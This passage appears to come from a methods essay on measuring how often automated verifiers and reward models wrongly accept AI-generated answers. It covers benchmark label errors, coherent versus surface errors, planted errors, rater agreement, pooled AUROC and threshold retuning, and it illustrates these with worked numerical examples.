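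Harder problems reduce the number of outputs needed to collect enough errors. At 50% accuracy, 800 outputs yield 400 errors. But the weakest generators may solve almost none of the harder problems, leaving too few correct answers to estimate how often the verifier accepts correct ones, so the set needs a range of difficulty. Harder problems are also more likely to have faulty labels.

### Where labels come from

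Getting labels from an answer key takes the least effort, but a program has to decide whether each answer matches the key. *Checking the Checkers* reports that on maths problems, rule-based programs are almost always right when they accept an answer, but they recognise only 86 to 93% of correct answers. On general science questions they recognise 35 to 58%. One audit of 226,000 rejected answers found that 38.5% were correct, and most of these differed from the key in language, format or notation. Settings also matter, as four configurations of widely used maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of equivalent answers.

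Zhou and colleagues dealt with this by rechecking answers that their first program rejected or could not parse. This recovers correct answers that the program missed, but it can't catch wrong answers that the program accepted. One of the two language models used in the recheck, Qwen2.5-72B, was also one of the verifiers under test. It was given the reference answer when labelling, so the overlap probably poses little risk, but a new study can avoid it by using different models for labelling and verification.

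Tests for computer programs can reject a correct program by requiring a detail the task didn't specify, and they can also accept a wrong one. *Checking the Checkers* reports that measured success rates on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, fell by up to 19.3 to 28.9% when researchers expanded its tests about 80-fold.

A formal proof checker leaves almost no doubt that a proof is valid, but it can't confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, examined five sets of problems written for Lean. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and a translator who picks the wrong type of number can change the problem without any warning. In another case, the translated assumptions contradicted one another, so anything could be proved from them and a trivial proof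 passed.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues' automatic tools raised 4,833 warnings over 13 versions of the benchmarks, which contain about 10,000 problems in all. A mechanical proof confirmed the fault for 398 of the warnings. The rest need human judgment, and because several versions are copies of one another, the total is not an error rate. They also found that at least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on a bug, since fixed, that let a proof appear successful without the usual check.

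Formal proofs have a more basic limitation for measuring false passes. A proof can show that an answer is right, but the lack of one does not show that it is wrong. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test that asks models for a Lean proof or disproof of 68 unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős. GPT-6 Astra solved two. All its other attempts, and every attempt by the four other models, ran out of budget without a verified proof. Measuring a false pass rate requires answers known to be wrong, and none of these outcomes identifies one.

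Translating a correct argument into Lean can be a huge task. For an earlier Erdős problem, an OpenAI model's 18-page proof took 1.2 million lines of Lean to formalize, mainly because it used a deep result missing from Lean's library. A verifier that accepted the 18-page proof would have been right long before the formal label existed.

Experts can judge prose proofs and open-ended work that no program can grade. But they are slow, they disagree, and the polished errors that fool a verifier can also fool them, as appears to have happened to the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Agreement among several experts helps only if they judge independently and have enough time.

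### How label errors can imitate the trend

Even rare labeling mistakes can make a verifier look worse as generators improve. Suppose two generators, one 60% accurate and the other 95% accurate, each produce 1,000 outputs. The verifier accepts 95% of correct outputs and 30% of wrong ones from either generator, and 2% of the correct outputs are mislabeled as wrong.

| | 60% accuracy | 95% accuracy |
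|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 600 | 950 |
| Wrong outputs | 400 | 50 |
| Correct outputs labelled wrong | 12 | 19 |
| All outputs labelled wrong | 412 | 69 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 120 | 15 |
| Mislabelled correct outputs accepted | 11.4 | 18.05 |
| Measured false pass rate | 131.4/412 = 32% | 33.05/69 = 48% |

The real false-pass rate is 30% in both columns. The weak generator's 12 mislabelled outputs have little effect on its measured rate because it has 400 real errors, but the strong generator's 19 make up more than a quarter of its outputs labelled as errors. The verifier correctly accepts nearly all of these mislabelled outputs, and each acceptance counts as a false pass.

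With *a*, *t* and *f* as before and *m* for the share of correct outputs labelled wrong,

measured false pass rate = ((1 − *a*)*f* + *amt*) / ((1 − *a*) + *am*).

As *a* approaches 1, the contribution of real errors to this formula approaches zero, and the measured rate approaches the true pass rate. At 99% accuracy, the measured rate is already 73%.

Matching the problems doesn't solve this and can make it worse. When an answer key is wrong, even a perfect generator seems to fail, so matching almost always keeps that problem. Suppose 30 of 1,000 problems have a wrong key and matching keeps 200 problems, including all 30. The share of problems with a wrong key rises from 3% to 15%. If the strong generator always solves those 30 and the weak one solves them a fifth of the time, the same verifier has a measured false pass rate of 40% for the strong generator and 32% for the weak one.

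Label errors could explain part of the rise in false acceptance from 32% to 83% that Zhou and colleagues measured with Qwen2.5-72B as the verifier. They probably don't explain all of it, because at least three quarters of Qwen3-32B's supposed errors would then have to be correct answers (0.32 + 0.68 × 0.75 = 0.83).

Labeling wrong programs as correct usually affects the trend less than the opposite mistake. If weak tests mislabel a few programs this way, the true pass rate barely changes because those programs join a large group of correct ones. But they also leave the group of errors, and they may be the most convincing errors, in which case the measured false pass rate is too low.

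### Two benchmarks with faulty labels

Label errors of this kind are common even in benchmarks that experts have checked. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, Epoch AI released a new version on 12 June that corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, which together make up 42% of the benchmark. Errors were about as common in Tier 4, the hardest group, where 19 of the 50 research-level problems were corrected or removed.

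After the corrections, scores rose and the ranking of models stayed broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch AI's posts. Scores would be expected to rise if faulty keys had been marking correct answers wrong. The stable ranking doesn't show that the old version was a good source of wrong answers, because a benchmark can rank generators correctly even if some of the answers it marks wrong are correct. A verifier tested on the old version would have been penalised for accepting those correct answers, most often with the generators that produced more of them.

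The 42% is a share of problems, so it can't be compared directly with the 2% of correct outputs in the example. The number of mislabeled outputs per faulty problem depends on the fault and on how many generators find the right answer.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects. In each task, a model has to fix a reported problem and pass hidden tests. Three experts had reviewed each task in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a new audit of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each of these tasks, and another team confirmed any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

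In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details specific to one solution. One test imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description didn't mention, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. For instance, the tests for one task came from a change that fixed three issues, but the description mentioned only one.

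The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 often failed. It corresponds to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks if all the unaudited ones are sound. But the 59.4% is more relevant for measuring false passes, because a strong generator's supposed errors come from the often-failed tasks.

OpenAI then recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. Some tests were too strict, and others checked so little that incomplete fixes passed. Human reviewers chose insufficient checking as the main issue in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the AI agents that also examined them. An automatic audit may therefore be better at finding correct fixes marked as wrong than incomplete fixes marked as correct.

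### Re-checking disputed labels

Rechecking labels only where the verifier disagrees with them biases the results in the verifier's favor. If the reviewer overturns a label, a verdict that counted as a mistake now counts as correct. Verdicts that match their labels are never rechecked, so none can become mistakes, and the verifier's figures can only improve.

Reviewing disagreements between the verifier and the labels also misses errors that both treat as correct. Suppose a generator makes 50 errors, the verifier accepts 15 of them, and weak tests label five of those 15 as correct. The measured false pass rate is then 10/45, or 22%, instead of 15/50, or 30%.

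OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro suggests a better way to handle the reviewers, though not a complete way to choose the cases. Five engineers formed their own judgment of each task before they saw the automatic analysis, and passed disagreements on for further review. But they saw only the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, which left 445 without human review. For verifier labels, a fairer procedure would be:

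1. For each generator, sort the outputs into four groups by label (correct or wrong) and verdict (accepted or rejected).
2. Draw a random sample from every group, including the two in which label and verdict agree. Review small groups in full.
3. Shuffle the outputs and hide the label, the verdict and the generator's name. Have at least two reviewers judge each output independently, and send disagreements to another reviewer. If an AI model assists, it should not be the verifier or a close relative of it.
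4. Keep an "undecided" category and report its size.
5. If the fault lies in the answer key or a test, correct it and relabel every generator's outputs on that problem.
6. Scale the results of each sample up to the size of its group, and publish both the original and the corrected rates.

The table below applies this to the generator with 95% accuracy. The group sizes follow from the earlier example, but the number of overturned labels in each group is invented.

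| Label and verdict | Outputs | Reviewed | Labels overturned | Estimated real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, accepted | 33 | 33 | 18 | 15 |
| Wrong, rejected | 36 | 36 | 1 | 35 |
| Correct, accepted | 884 | 100 | 1 | 9 |
| Correct, rejected | 47 | 47 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated false pass rate is (15 + 9)/59, or 41%. Without the one overturned label in the third group, it would be 15/50, or 30%. That label changes the estimate this much because the reviewers read only 100 of the 884 outputs, so each one represents about nine. If they read 400, each would represent about two. For a strong generator, reviewers therefore have to spend most of their effort on outputs that are labeled correct and that the verifier accepts.

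## Separating coherent errors from obvious ones

Even with reliable labels, we can't tell from an overall false pass rate whether a rise is due to coherent errors replacing surface errors. To find out, a study has to classify some errors as difficult to reject (the hard subset) and report the verdicts on them separately. The meaning of the result depends on the rule for choosing that subset.

| Rule | What it selects | Cost | Main weakness |
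|---|---|---|---|
| The generator rarely solves the problem | Errors on difficult problems | Repeated attempts at every problem | Includes obvious slips |
| The generator repeats the same wrong answer | Stable mistakes | About 15 more attempts per error | Misses convincing errors that occur only sometimes |
| A rater finds no surface error | Errors that look sound | Expert time | Raters overlook defects and disagree |
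| A researcher plants a small error in a correct solution | Mistakes of a known kind in a known place | Very little | May not resemble the generator's own errors |
| The error fooled some verifier | Whatever that verifier misses | One run of that verifier | Penalises verifiers that resemble it |

Only the rater's judgment addresses coherence directly. The other rules are cheaper substitutes.

All of these rules except planting also select correct outputs that were mislabeled as wrong. *Checking the Checkers* describes a study in which 16.4% of a model's answers marked wrong were correct, because the answer key was incomplete or the program comparing answers had failed. The rules select such outputs because they have no surface errors, the generator often repeats them, and most verifiers accept them. A wrong answer key also makes an easy problem look difficult.

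Suppose 100 outputs are labelled as errors, but 10 of them are actually correct. A rater finds surface errors in 50 of the 90 real errors and in none of the 10 correct outputs. Removing those 50 leaves a hard subset of 50 outputs, and the mislabelled share doubles from 10% to 20%. Reviewers should therefore check every label in the hard subset, even if they only sample the rest.

### Errors that fooled a verifier

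The quickest way to find errors that are difficult to reject is to keep the ones a verifier accepts, but testing the same verifier on them is circular. If it gives the same verdicts, its false pass rate on this subset is 100%, whether it originally accepted 90 of 100 errors or just one.

If the verdicts are partly random, a second run on the accepted errors gives a lower acceptance rate, but not necessarily a more useful one. For example, if every error has a 30% chance of acceptance on each run, the accepted errors are no harder to detect than the others, and a second run accepts about 30% of them.

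Circular selection can also make a new verifier look better than it is. Suppose an old and a new verifier are tested on the same 100 errors, and each accepts 30 of them, independently of the other. Of the 30 errors that the old verifier accepted, the new one accepts only about 30%. A team that tested the new verifier only on those 30 errors would report a large improvement, even though both verifiers have the same false acceptance rate on the full set.

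A separate verifier can select the errors instead. The tested verifier's false pass rate on the subset is then

share of errors that both accept / share of errors that the selecting verifier accepts.

If the selecting verifier accepts 30 of 100 errors and the tested verifier accepts 18 of those 30, the rate is 18/30, or 60%. The procedure doesn't guarantee this result, but the result depends on how similar the two verifiers are. *Checking the Checkers* reports that nine frontier judges provide only about two effective votes because their mistakes overlap so much. A verifier closely related to the selecting one will tend to look worse than an equally good verifier with different weaknesses. It helps to repeat the selection with verifiers from two or three other developers and report each result.

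A team can use held-out data to learn from the tested verifier's own mistakes without circularity. It splits the problems in two and studies the errors the verifier accepted in one half. If many of them omit a case, for example, the team writes this down as a rule and applies it to the other half without looking at the verdicts there. The split has to be by problem, because several attempts at one problem often contain the same mistake.

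### Errors that the generator repeats

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sorted errors by whether the model repeated them. They recorded each model's answer with random sampling switched off and, if it was wrong, drew 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5, which allows some variation. Two answers matched if each implied the other. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 answers matched the original, and inconsistent otherwise.

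The questions came from TriviaQA and from SciQ, a set of science questions with short answers. Llama-3.1-70B labelled the answers by comparing them with the reference answers, and a manual review disagreed with 1 of 300 labels.

Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error in nine models from the Qwen family (3 to 72 billion parameters) and the Llama family (1 to 70 billion). Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models got larger, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so they made up a growing share of all errors.

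A larger share of self-consistent errors could by itself raise the overall false pass rate. If a verifier accepts 80% of self-consistent errors and 30% of the others, its false pass rate is 40% for a small model with 200 self-consistent errors out of 1,000 errors, and 55% for a large model with 200 out of 400.

To compare how well different methods detect self-consistent and inconsistent errors, Tan and colleagues built a separate set of each, equal in size, and added the same number of correct answers to both. The table gives the AUROC for answers by Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ.

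| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the generator whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Trained probe | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Trained probe with a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Semantic entropy measures how much a generator's answers to the same question vary in meaning, and a high value suggests an error. The method draws ten answers, groups those that mean the same, and computes −Σ *q* log *q*, where *q* is the share of answers in each group. Ten equivalent answers give zero, and an even split between two meanings gives 0.69.

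The AUROC falls from 0.88 to 0.46 partly because of how the errors were selected. Self-consistent errors are by definition those whose meaning does not vary, so their entropy should be zero or close to it. If it is exactly zero for all of them, no error can have a higher entropy than a correct answer, and every comparison is at best a tie. Since a tie counts as half, the AUROC is then *c*/2, where *c* is the share of correct answers that also have zero entropy. An AUROC of 0.46 would correspond to *c* = 0.92. The result confirms that checking for repetition cannot catch repeated errors, but it is little evidence about verifiers that work differently.

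The probe is better evidence because it does not measure repetition. It is a small neural network that reads the generator's hidden states, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text, and learns from labelled examples to predict whether the answer is correct. Its AUROC still fell from 0.92 to 0.79. The fall was between 0.06 and 0.14 across all four generators and both question sets. When Tan and colleagues trained the probe on TriviaQA and tested it on SciQ, the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B fell further, from 0.91 to 0.73.

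For the self-consistent test, these probes' training set contained only self-consistent errors, an advantage that a deployed probe might lack. A probe trained on a natural mixture of errors might learn mostly to recognise the inconsistent ones.

#### Reading a second model's internal states

Self-consistent errors often differ between models. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent one. Tan and colleagues took this to suggest that a second model might contain information the generator lacks.

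They gave the question and the generator's answer to the second model, which read them without writing anything. They took its hidden states and trained another probe on them. The final score combines the two probes:

score = (1 − λ) × generator's probe + λ × second model's probe.

They chose λ, a weight between 0 and 1, by testing values in steps of 0.05 on separate validation data. For Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, using Qwen2.5-14B as the second model raised AUROC from 0.79 to 0.87 on self-consistent errors and from 0.92 to 0.94 on inconsistent errors. This closed about half of the AUROC gap between the two kinds of error.

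Some of this gain may come from the second model's greater size. With Qwen2.5-7B as the generator, its own probe had an AUROC of 0.825 on self-consistent errors. Adding Llama-3.1-70B raised this to 0.879, with most of the weight (λ = 0.85) on the larger model's score. But adding Llama-3.2-3B, which is less than half the generator's size, still raised the AUROC to 0.845.

#### Repetition and coherence

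Repetition is an imperfect proxy for coherence. Many SciQ answers are a single phrase, so they have no steps that could be consistent or inconsistent with each other. A generator that drops the same minus sign in every attempt repeats an error that a reader can easily spot. A generator may also misread a problem in one attempt out of five and reason correctly from the misreading. That error is coherent, but its answer will differ from the other four.

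The rule is also strict. If a generator gives a particular wrong answer with probability *q* on each independent attempt, all 15 attempts will repeat it with probability *q*¹⁵, which is 86% for *q* = 0.99, 46% for 0.95 and 21% for 0.90. A mistake that the generator makes nine times out of ten will therefore usually count as inconsistent. More errors would count as self-consistent at a lower temperature or with fewer attempts, so studies have to report both settings.

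Generating fifteen extra attempts for each of 400 errors adds 6,000 outputs. A study that already has 64 attempts per problem can instead record the share of those attempts that give each wrong answer. Reporting this share also avoids the sharp cut-off, since readers can see whether false passes rise steadily with repetition.

### Errors on difficult problems

Selecting by pass rate is even simpler, but it selects problems rather than errors, and a difficult problem can produce any kind of error. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) reports how well several reward models (trained scoring models) separated correct from incorrect answers by the generator, Llama-3.1-8B, first on all problems in a set and then on only those it solved in fewer than 20% of its attempts. These are some of the AUROCs on MATH-500.

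| Reward model | All problems | Pass rate below 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen PRM | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Eurus PRM | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| GRM | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| InternLM2 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| URM | 0.43 | 0.51 |

On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine reward models scored between 0.51 and 0.60 on all problems and between 0.44 and 0.52 on the difficult ones.

Part of the decline in AUROC on difficult problems can come from the way AUROC is calculated, rather than from more convincing errors. Suppose a generator solves an easy problem in nine of ten attempts and a difficult one in one of ten. A scoring model ignores the solutions and gives 0.8 to every answer to the easy problem and 0.3 to every answer to the difficult one, so it can't separate correct from incorrect answers to either problem. Its AUROC over both problems is still 0.90, because most correct answers belong to the easy problem.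 On the difficult problem alone, its AUROC is 0.50.

Bae's difficult subset differs in its correct answers as well as its errors, and a verifier may reject more of those correct answers, as Zhou and colleagues found on difficult problems. Tan and colleagues paired both kinds of error with equal numbers of correct answers, so a lower AUROC suggested that the errors were responsible.

Bae did not classify errors as coherent or obvious, so the results cannot show how much the two subsets overlap. A hypothetical generator that attempts three problems 16 times each shows how the subsets can differ.

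| Problem | Correct attempts | Attempts with the most common wrong answer | Other wrong attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 14 |
| C | 12 | 4 | 0 |

The pass-rate rule selects the errors on A and B, while the repetition rule selects only those on A. The 14 scattered answers to B might include abandoned calculations and contradictions that any verifier would catch. Both rules leave out the four identical answers to C, which might all come from one plausible misreading.

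The pass-rate rule also needs to use the same set of problems for every generator. If each generator's own pass rate decides which problems are difficult, every generator gets a different subset, and difficulty is again unmatched when they are compared. Averaging pass rates over all the generators, or taking them from models outside the comparison, gives a single set.

A subset chosen this way is still useful for measuring how a verifier performs near the limit of the generator's ability, but it should be called "difficult problems" rather than "coherent errors".

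### Planted errors

A researcher who plants an error in a correct solution knows exactly where it is. The altered and original solutions also address the same problem in the same style and at about the same length, so a verifier's preference for longer answers cannot explain why it judges them differently.

AceMath-7B-RM's false pass rate of 2.0% comes from a test of this kind. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) took correct answers to GSM8K problems and changed numbers in half of them, leaving 747 correct and 747 corrupted answers. AceMath accepted about 15 of the corrupted answers, while a reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B accepted 21.6%. In a similar test on programs, another reward model accepted 53% of the solutions with planted bugs.

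An invented problem shows why such errors can be easier to reject than natural ones. A shop has 4 boxes of 6 pens and sells 5 pens from each box. How many pens are left?

| Version | Solution | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4 × 6 = 24, 4 × 5 = 20, 24 − 20 = 4 | Correct |
| One number changed | 4 × 6 = 27, 4 × 5 = 20, 24 − 20 = 4 | Surface error, though the final answer is right |
| Changed number carried forward | 4 × 6 = 27, 4 × 5 = 20, 27 − 20 = 7 | Surface error |
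| Problem misread | 4 × 6 = 24, 24 − 5 = 19 | Coherent error |

A verifier can reject the second and third versions by checking one multiplication. To reject the last, it has to check the solution against the problem, in which the shop sold 5 pens from each box, not 5 in total. Randomly changing numbers mostly produces errors that a verifier can find by arithmetic, but a capable generator is more likely to misread a problem than to multiply 4 by 6 incorrectly.

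At this threshold, AceMath was also strict with correct answers. A more lenient threshold would have accepted more of them, and probably more corrupted answers too.

Planted errors are not always easy to detect. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, tested several model families on multiple-choice questions, programs and multi-step problems. It reports that models often missed local errors in nearly correct solutions and were better at accepting correct work than at rejecting incorrect work. Giving them explicit grading criteria improved their accuracy. A single fault among many sound steps may be harder to find than the several faults in a poor solution, so the false pass rate on natural errors could be higher or lower than the rate on planted ones.

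Whether a verifier catches an error can also depend on where the error appears. *Self-Correction Bench* tested 14 models without extended reasoning by planting the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own earlier output. The models could correct the error in the user's message but missed it in their own output 64.5% of the time on average. Appending the word "Wait" reduced these misses by 89.3%. A planted-error test should therefore present solutions to the verifier exactly as it will receive them in use.

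One way to plant a coherent error is to change the problem instead of the solution. If the changed problem says "the shop sells 5 pens in total", a correct solution to it is a coherent but wrong solution to the original. A generator can write many such solutions without anyone having to introduce a false calculation.

Planting errors can also help explain why false acceptance rises with generator strength. A researcher could insert the same kind of error into correct solutions from a weak and a strong generator. If the verifier accepts a larger share of the strong generator's altered solutions, the style of the surrounding text probably contributes to the trend. If it accepts equal shares, the trend more likely comes from differences in the errors the generators make on their own. Measuring the size of the trend still requires those natural errors.

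### A rating procedure for two people

Natural errors take far more work to classify. *Hard2Verify* (2026), a benchmark of frontier models' solutions to recent, open-ended maths questions, took over 500 hours of human labour to annotate step by step. In a study with 100 errors from each of six generators, two raters who each spend 15 minutes on every error would need 300 hours in total.

The following procedure assumes that reviewers have already checked the reference labels.

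1. Draw the same number of wrong outputs from each generator, using matched problems. Add some correct outputs, about one for every four wrong ones, without telling the raters which they are.
2. Remove the generator's name and the verifier's verdict, score and explanation. Shuffle the outputs.
3. Give each rater five minutes per output to look for surface errors, without the reference answer. A defect counts only if the rater can quote it and explain the fault without solving the problem. Examples are two statements that contradict each other, a written calculation that gives a different result when repeated, and a missing final answer.
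4. Show the reference answer and, if possible, a worked solution. For each output without a surface error, the rater marks the earliest wrong step or premise and checks whether the later steps follow from it. If they do, the error is coherent. If they don't, it goes into a third category, "other".
5. If a rater can find no error in an output labelled wrong, send it back for another label check.
6. Have both raters record their decisions separately before they discuss anything. A third person settles disagreements, but the original ratings stay in the published data.

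Raters may need guidance on cases like the primes problem. Under the rule in step 3, GPT-4o's error is coherent, because a rater can refute it only by thinking of the case in which both people pick 2, which is part of solving the problem. Another team could reasonably count it as a surface error. The raters should practise on 20 or 30 outputs that the study won't use, and write down how they will classify such cases before they begin.

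The correct outputs show how often raters report surface errors that aren't there. If raters report surface errors in 8% of the correct outputs, some of the ones they report in wrong outputs are probably imaginary too.

A language model can do a first pass at separating coherent errors from obvious ones if it is unrelated to the tested verifier, as in the label check. If it misses the same defects as the verifier, the outputs it labels coherent will include many that the verifier accepts, which makes the selection partly circular.

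#### Reporting agreement

The share of outputs on which two raters agree can look high by chance alone. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Bae gives an example from a literature survey in which two codings of 50 papers agreed on 41 of them, or 82%, about whether a paper had a certain property. One coding contained 15 yes labels and the other contained 8. By chance, both labels would be yes for 0.30 × 0.16 of the papers and no for 0.70 × 0.84, which makes 63.6% in total. Kappa is (0.82 − 0.636)/(1 − 0.636), or 0.51, so the codings achieved only about half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

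Kappa also depends on how common each category is, which matters when generators differ in strength. Suppose two raters agree on 90 of 100 errors from each of two generators.

| | Weak generator | Strong generator |
|---|---|---|
| Both say coherent | 45 | 86 |
| Only the first rater says coherent | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second rater says coherent | 5 | 5 |
| Both say surface | 45 | 4 |
| Agreement | 90% | 90% |
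| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.39 |

Kappa can be lower for the strong generator even when the raters are equally careful, because nearly all its errors are coherent and two people who always said "coherent" would also agree most of the time. A study should publish the four counts for each generator with the agreement and kappa.

Disagreements between raters also make the false pass rate on coherent errors uncertain. Suppose both raters call 90 errors coherent, and the verifier accepts 72 of them. The raters disagree about another 30, and the verifier accepts 15 of those. The false pass rate is 80% (72/90) if both raters must call an error coherent for it to count, and 72.5% (87/120) if one rater is enough. If the gap between two generators is smaller than this 7.5-point difference, the ratings are too uncertain to show which generator's coherent errors are harder to reject.

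## Computing AUROC, false pass rates and balanced accuracy

After raters sort the errors, a study can report how well the verifier does on each kind. An overall figure is a weighted average of those results, and the weights differ between generators.

### Why pooled figures hide coherent errors

To see this for AUROC, take one error and find the share of correct outputs that score higher, counting ties as half. The AUROC is the average of these shares over all errors. If we split the errors into coherent and surface errors and compare both groups with the same correct outputs, the average splits as well. With *w* for the share of errors that are coherent,

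pooled AUROC = *w* × AUROC on coherent errors + (1 − *w*) × AUROC on surface errors.

The false pass rate is also an average over errors, so it follows the same rule. Suppose a verifier has an AUROC of 0.95 on surface errors and accepts 5% of them, but has an AUROC of 0.60 on coherent errors and accepts 55% of them.

| | Weak generator | Strong generator |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent share of errors | 20% | 70% |
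| Pooled AUROC | 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.88 | 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.705 |
| Pooled false pass rate | 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 55% = 15% | 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 55% = 40% |

The verifier's performance on each kind of error is the same in both columns, so the fall in AUROC from 0.88 to 0.705 comes entirely from the change in the mix of errors. Users still face the higher false pass rate. Even when the overall AUROC is 0.88, the verifier is only slightly better than chance on coherent errors.

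*Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) reports an extreme case with verifiers that each check one requirement of a task. On GSM8K, a solution had to give the right answer and put it in a box, and one verifier checked only the box. Further training raised the share of solutions with a boxed answer from 42% to 98%, and the share of failed solutions with a boxed wrong answer from 16% to 96%. The box verifier's AUROC for overall success fell from 0.92 to 0.51, although the verifier still separated successful solutions from unboxed ones almost perfectly (0.997 before and 0.995 after). A flawless box checker would have shown almost the same fall. It gives successful solutions and boxed wrong ones the same score, so with 96% of failures boxed, its AUROC would be 0.04 × 1 + 0.96 × 0.5 = 0.52.

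We can't recover the AUROC on coherent errors from the pooled AUROC, *A*, even if we know the share of errors that are coherent, *w*. Cieślak and Łubiński's bounds put it between (*A* − (1 − *w*))/*w* and *A*/*w*, cut off at 0 and 1. For the weak generator, that range is 0.40 to 1. If only 10% of its errors were coherent, a pooled AUROC of 0.88 would be consistent with any value, even 0, where every coherent error outscores every correct output.

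The mix of errors can also change which of two verifiers has the higher pooled AUROC. Suppose a second verifier has an AUROC of 0.85 on surface errors and 0.75 on coherent ones. That is 0.10 lower than the first verifier on surface errors and 0.15 higher on coherent ones, so the second has the higher pooled AUROC once the coherent share exceeds 0.10/(0.10 + 0.15), or 40%. A team that chose its verifier using the weak generator's outputs would pick the first one (0.88 against 0.83), which would be the worse of the two after a switch to the strong generator (0.705 against 0.78).

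Cieślak and Łubiński produced such a reversal with GoEmotions, a set of online comments labelled by emotion. The target was comments that expressed neither annoyance nor gratitude. A score built to detect annoyance had an AUROC of 0.679 for detecting it, while a score that also included information about gratitude had an AUROC of 0.570. On the full target, the mixed score had the higher AUROC, 0.681 compared with 0.442. They chose this pair of emotions after the fact to demonstrate the effect, so the example doesn't show how common such reversals are.

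To compare generators fairly, a study can apply one fixed mix of errors to all of them. If the verifier accepts 65% of the strong generator's coherent errors instead of 55%, the strong generator's pooled false pass rate is 47%, 32 percentage points above the weak generator's 15%. With the weak generator's mix, the strong generator's rate would be 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 65%, or 17%, so harder coherent errors account for 2 of the 32 points. With the strong generator's mix, they account for 7 points, because the rate would be 40% if the verifier accepted only 55% of coherent errors. Neither split is more correct, so the study needs to choose its mix in advance or report both splits.

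### Freezing and retuning the threshold

Zhou and colleagues found that both pass rates rose. This could be due to leniency towards strong generators, which a stricter threshold would correct. The errors could also now score almost as high as the correct outputs, in which case no threshold will help much.

Researchers can separate the two by measuring the rates twice. First they choose a threshold on an earlier generator's outputs and apply it unchanged to the new generator's outputs. Then they choose a new threshold for the new generator and measure again. The table shows invented scores from 1 to 6 for 100 correct and 100 wrong outputs from an earlier generator and from each of two possible successors.

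| Outputs | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier generator, correct | 0 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 35 | 0 |
| Earlier generator, wrong | 30 | 30 | 35 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Successor A, correct | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 35 |
| Successor A, wrong | 0 | 30 | 30 | 35 | 5 | 0 |
| Successor B, correct | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 35 |
| Successor B, wrong | 0 | 30 | 30 | 5 | 25 | 10 |

For the earlier generator, accepting scores of 4 or more gives the largest difference between the true and false pass rates, and therefore the highest balanced accuracy.

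| | Earlier generator | Successor A | Successor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True / false pass rate, frozen threshold | 85% / 5% | 95% / 40% | 95% / 40% |
| Balanced accuracy, frozen threshold | 0.90 | 0.775 | 0.775 |
| Best threshold | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| True / false pass rate, retuned threshold | 85% / 5% | 85% / 5% | 95% / 40% |
| Balanced accuracy, retuned threshold | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.775 |
| AUROC | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.805 |

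With the frozen threshold, the two successors look identical. For A, every score has gone up by one point, and raising the threshold by one point restores the old rates. For B, retuning changes nothing because a third of the errors now score 5 or 6. In general,

fall in balanced accuracy = (retuned − frozen) + (earlier − retuned).

The first bracket measures threshold drift, and the second measures lost discrimination. A real comparison will usually contain some of each.

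The frozen result shows how a deployed system performs when someone replaces the generator but leaves the verifier unchanged. The retuned result shows how well the system could perform if someone labelled enough new outputs to set the threshold again. Retuning on the same outputs used for the final figures makes the verifier look better than it is, because the threshold may fit chance features of that sample. Collot and colleagues therefore recommend separate labelled data for tuning. Researchers can split the new generator's problems in half, tune the threshold on one half and measure performance on the other.

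Bae set thresholds on half of the problems so that reward models accepted 1% or 5% of the wrong answers there. Across all the problems, the actual rates were 1.0 to 1.2% for the lower target and 5.0% for the higher one. This agreement is less impressive because those problems include the half used to set the thresholds. The answers also all came from one generator, and keeping a threshold fixed across generators is a harder test.

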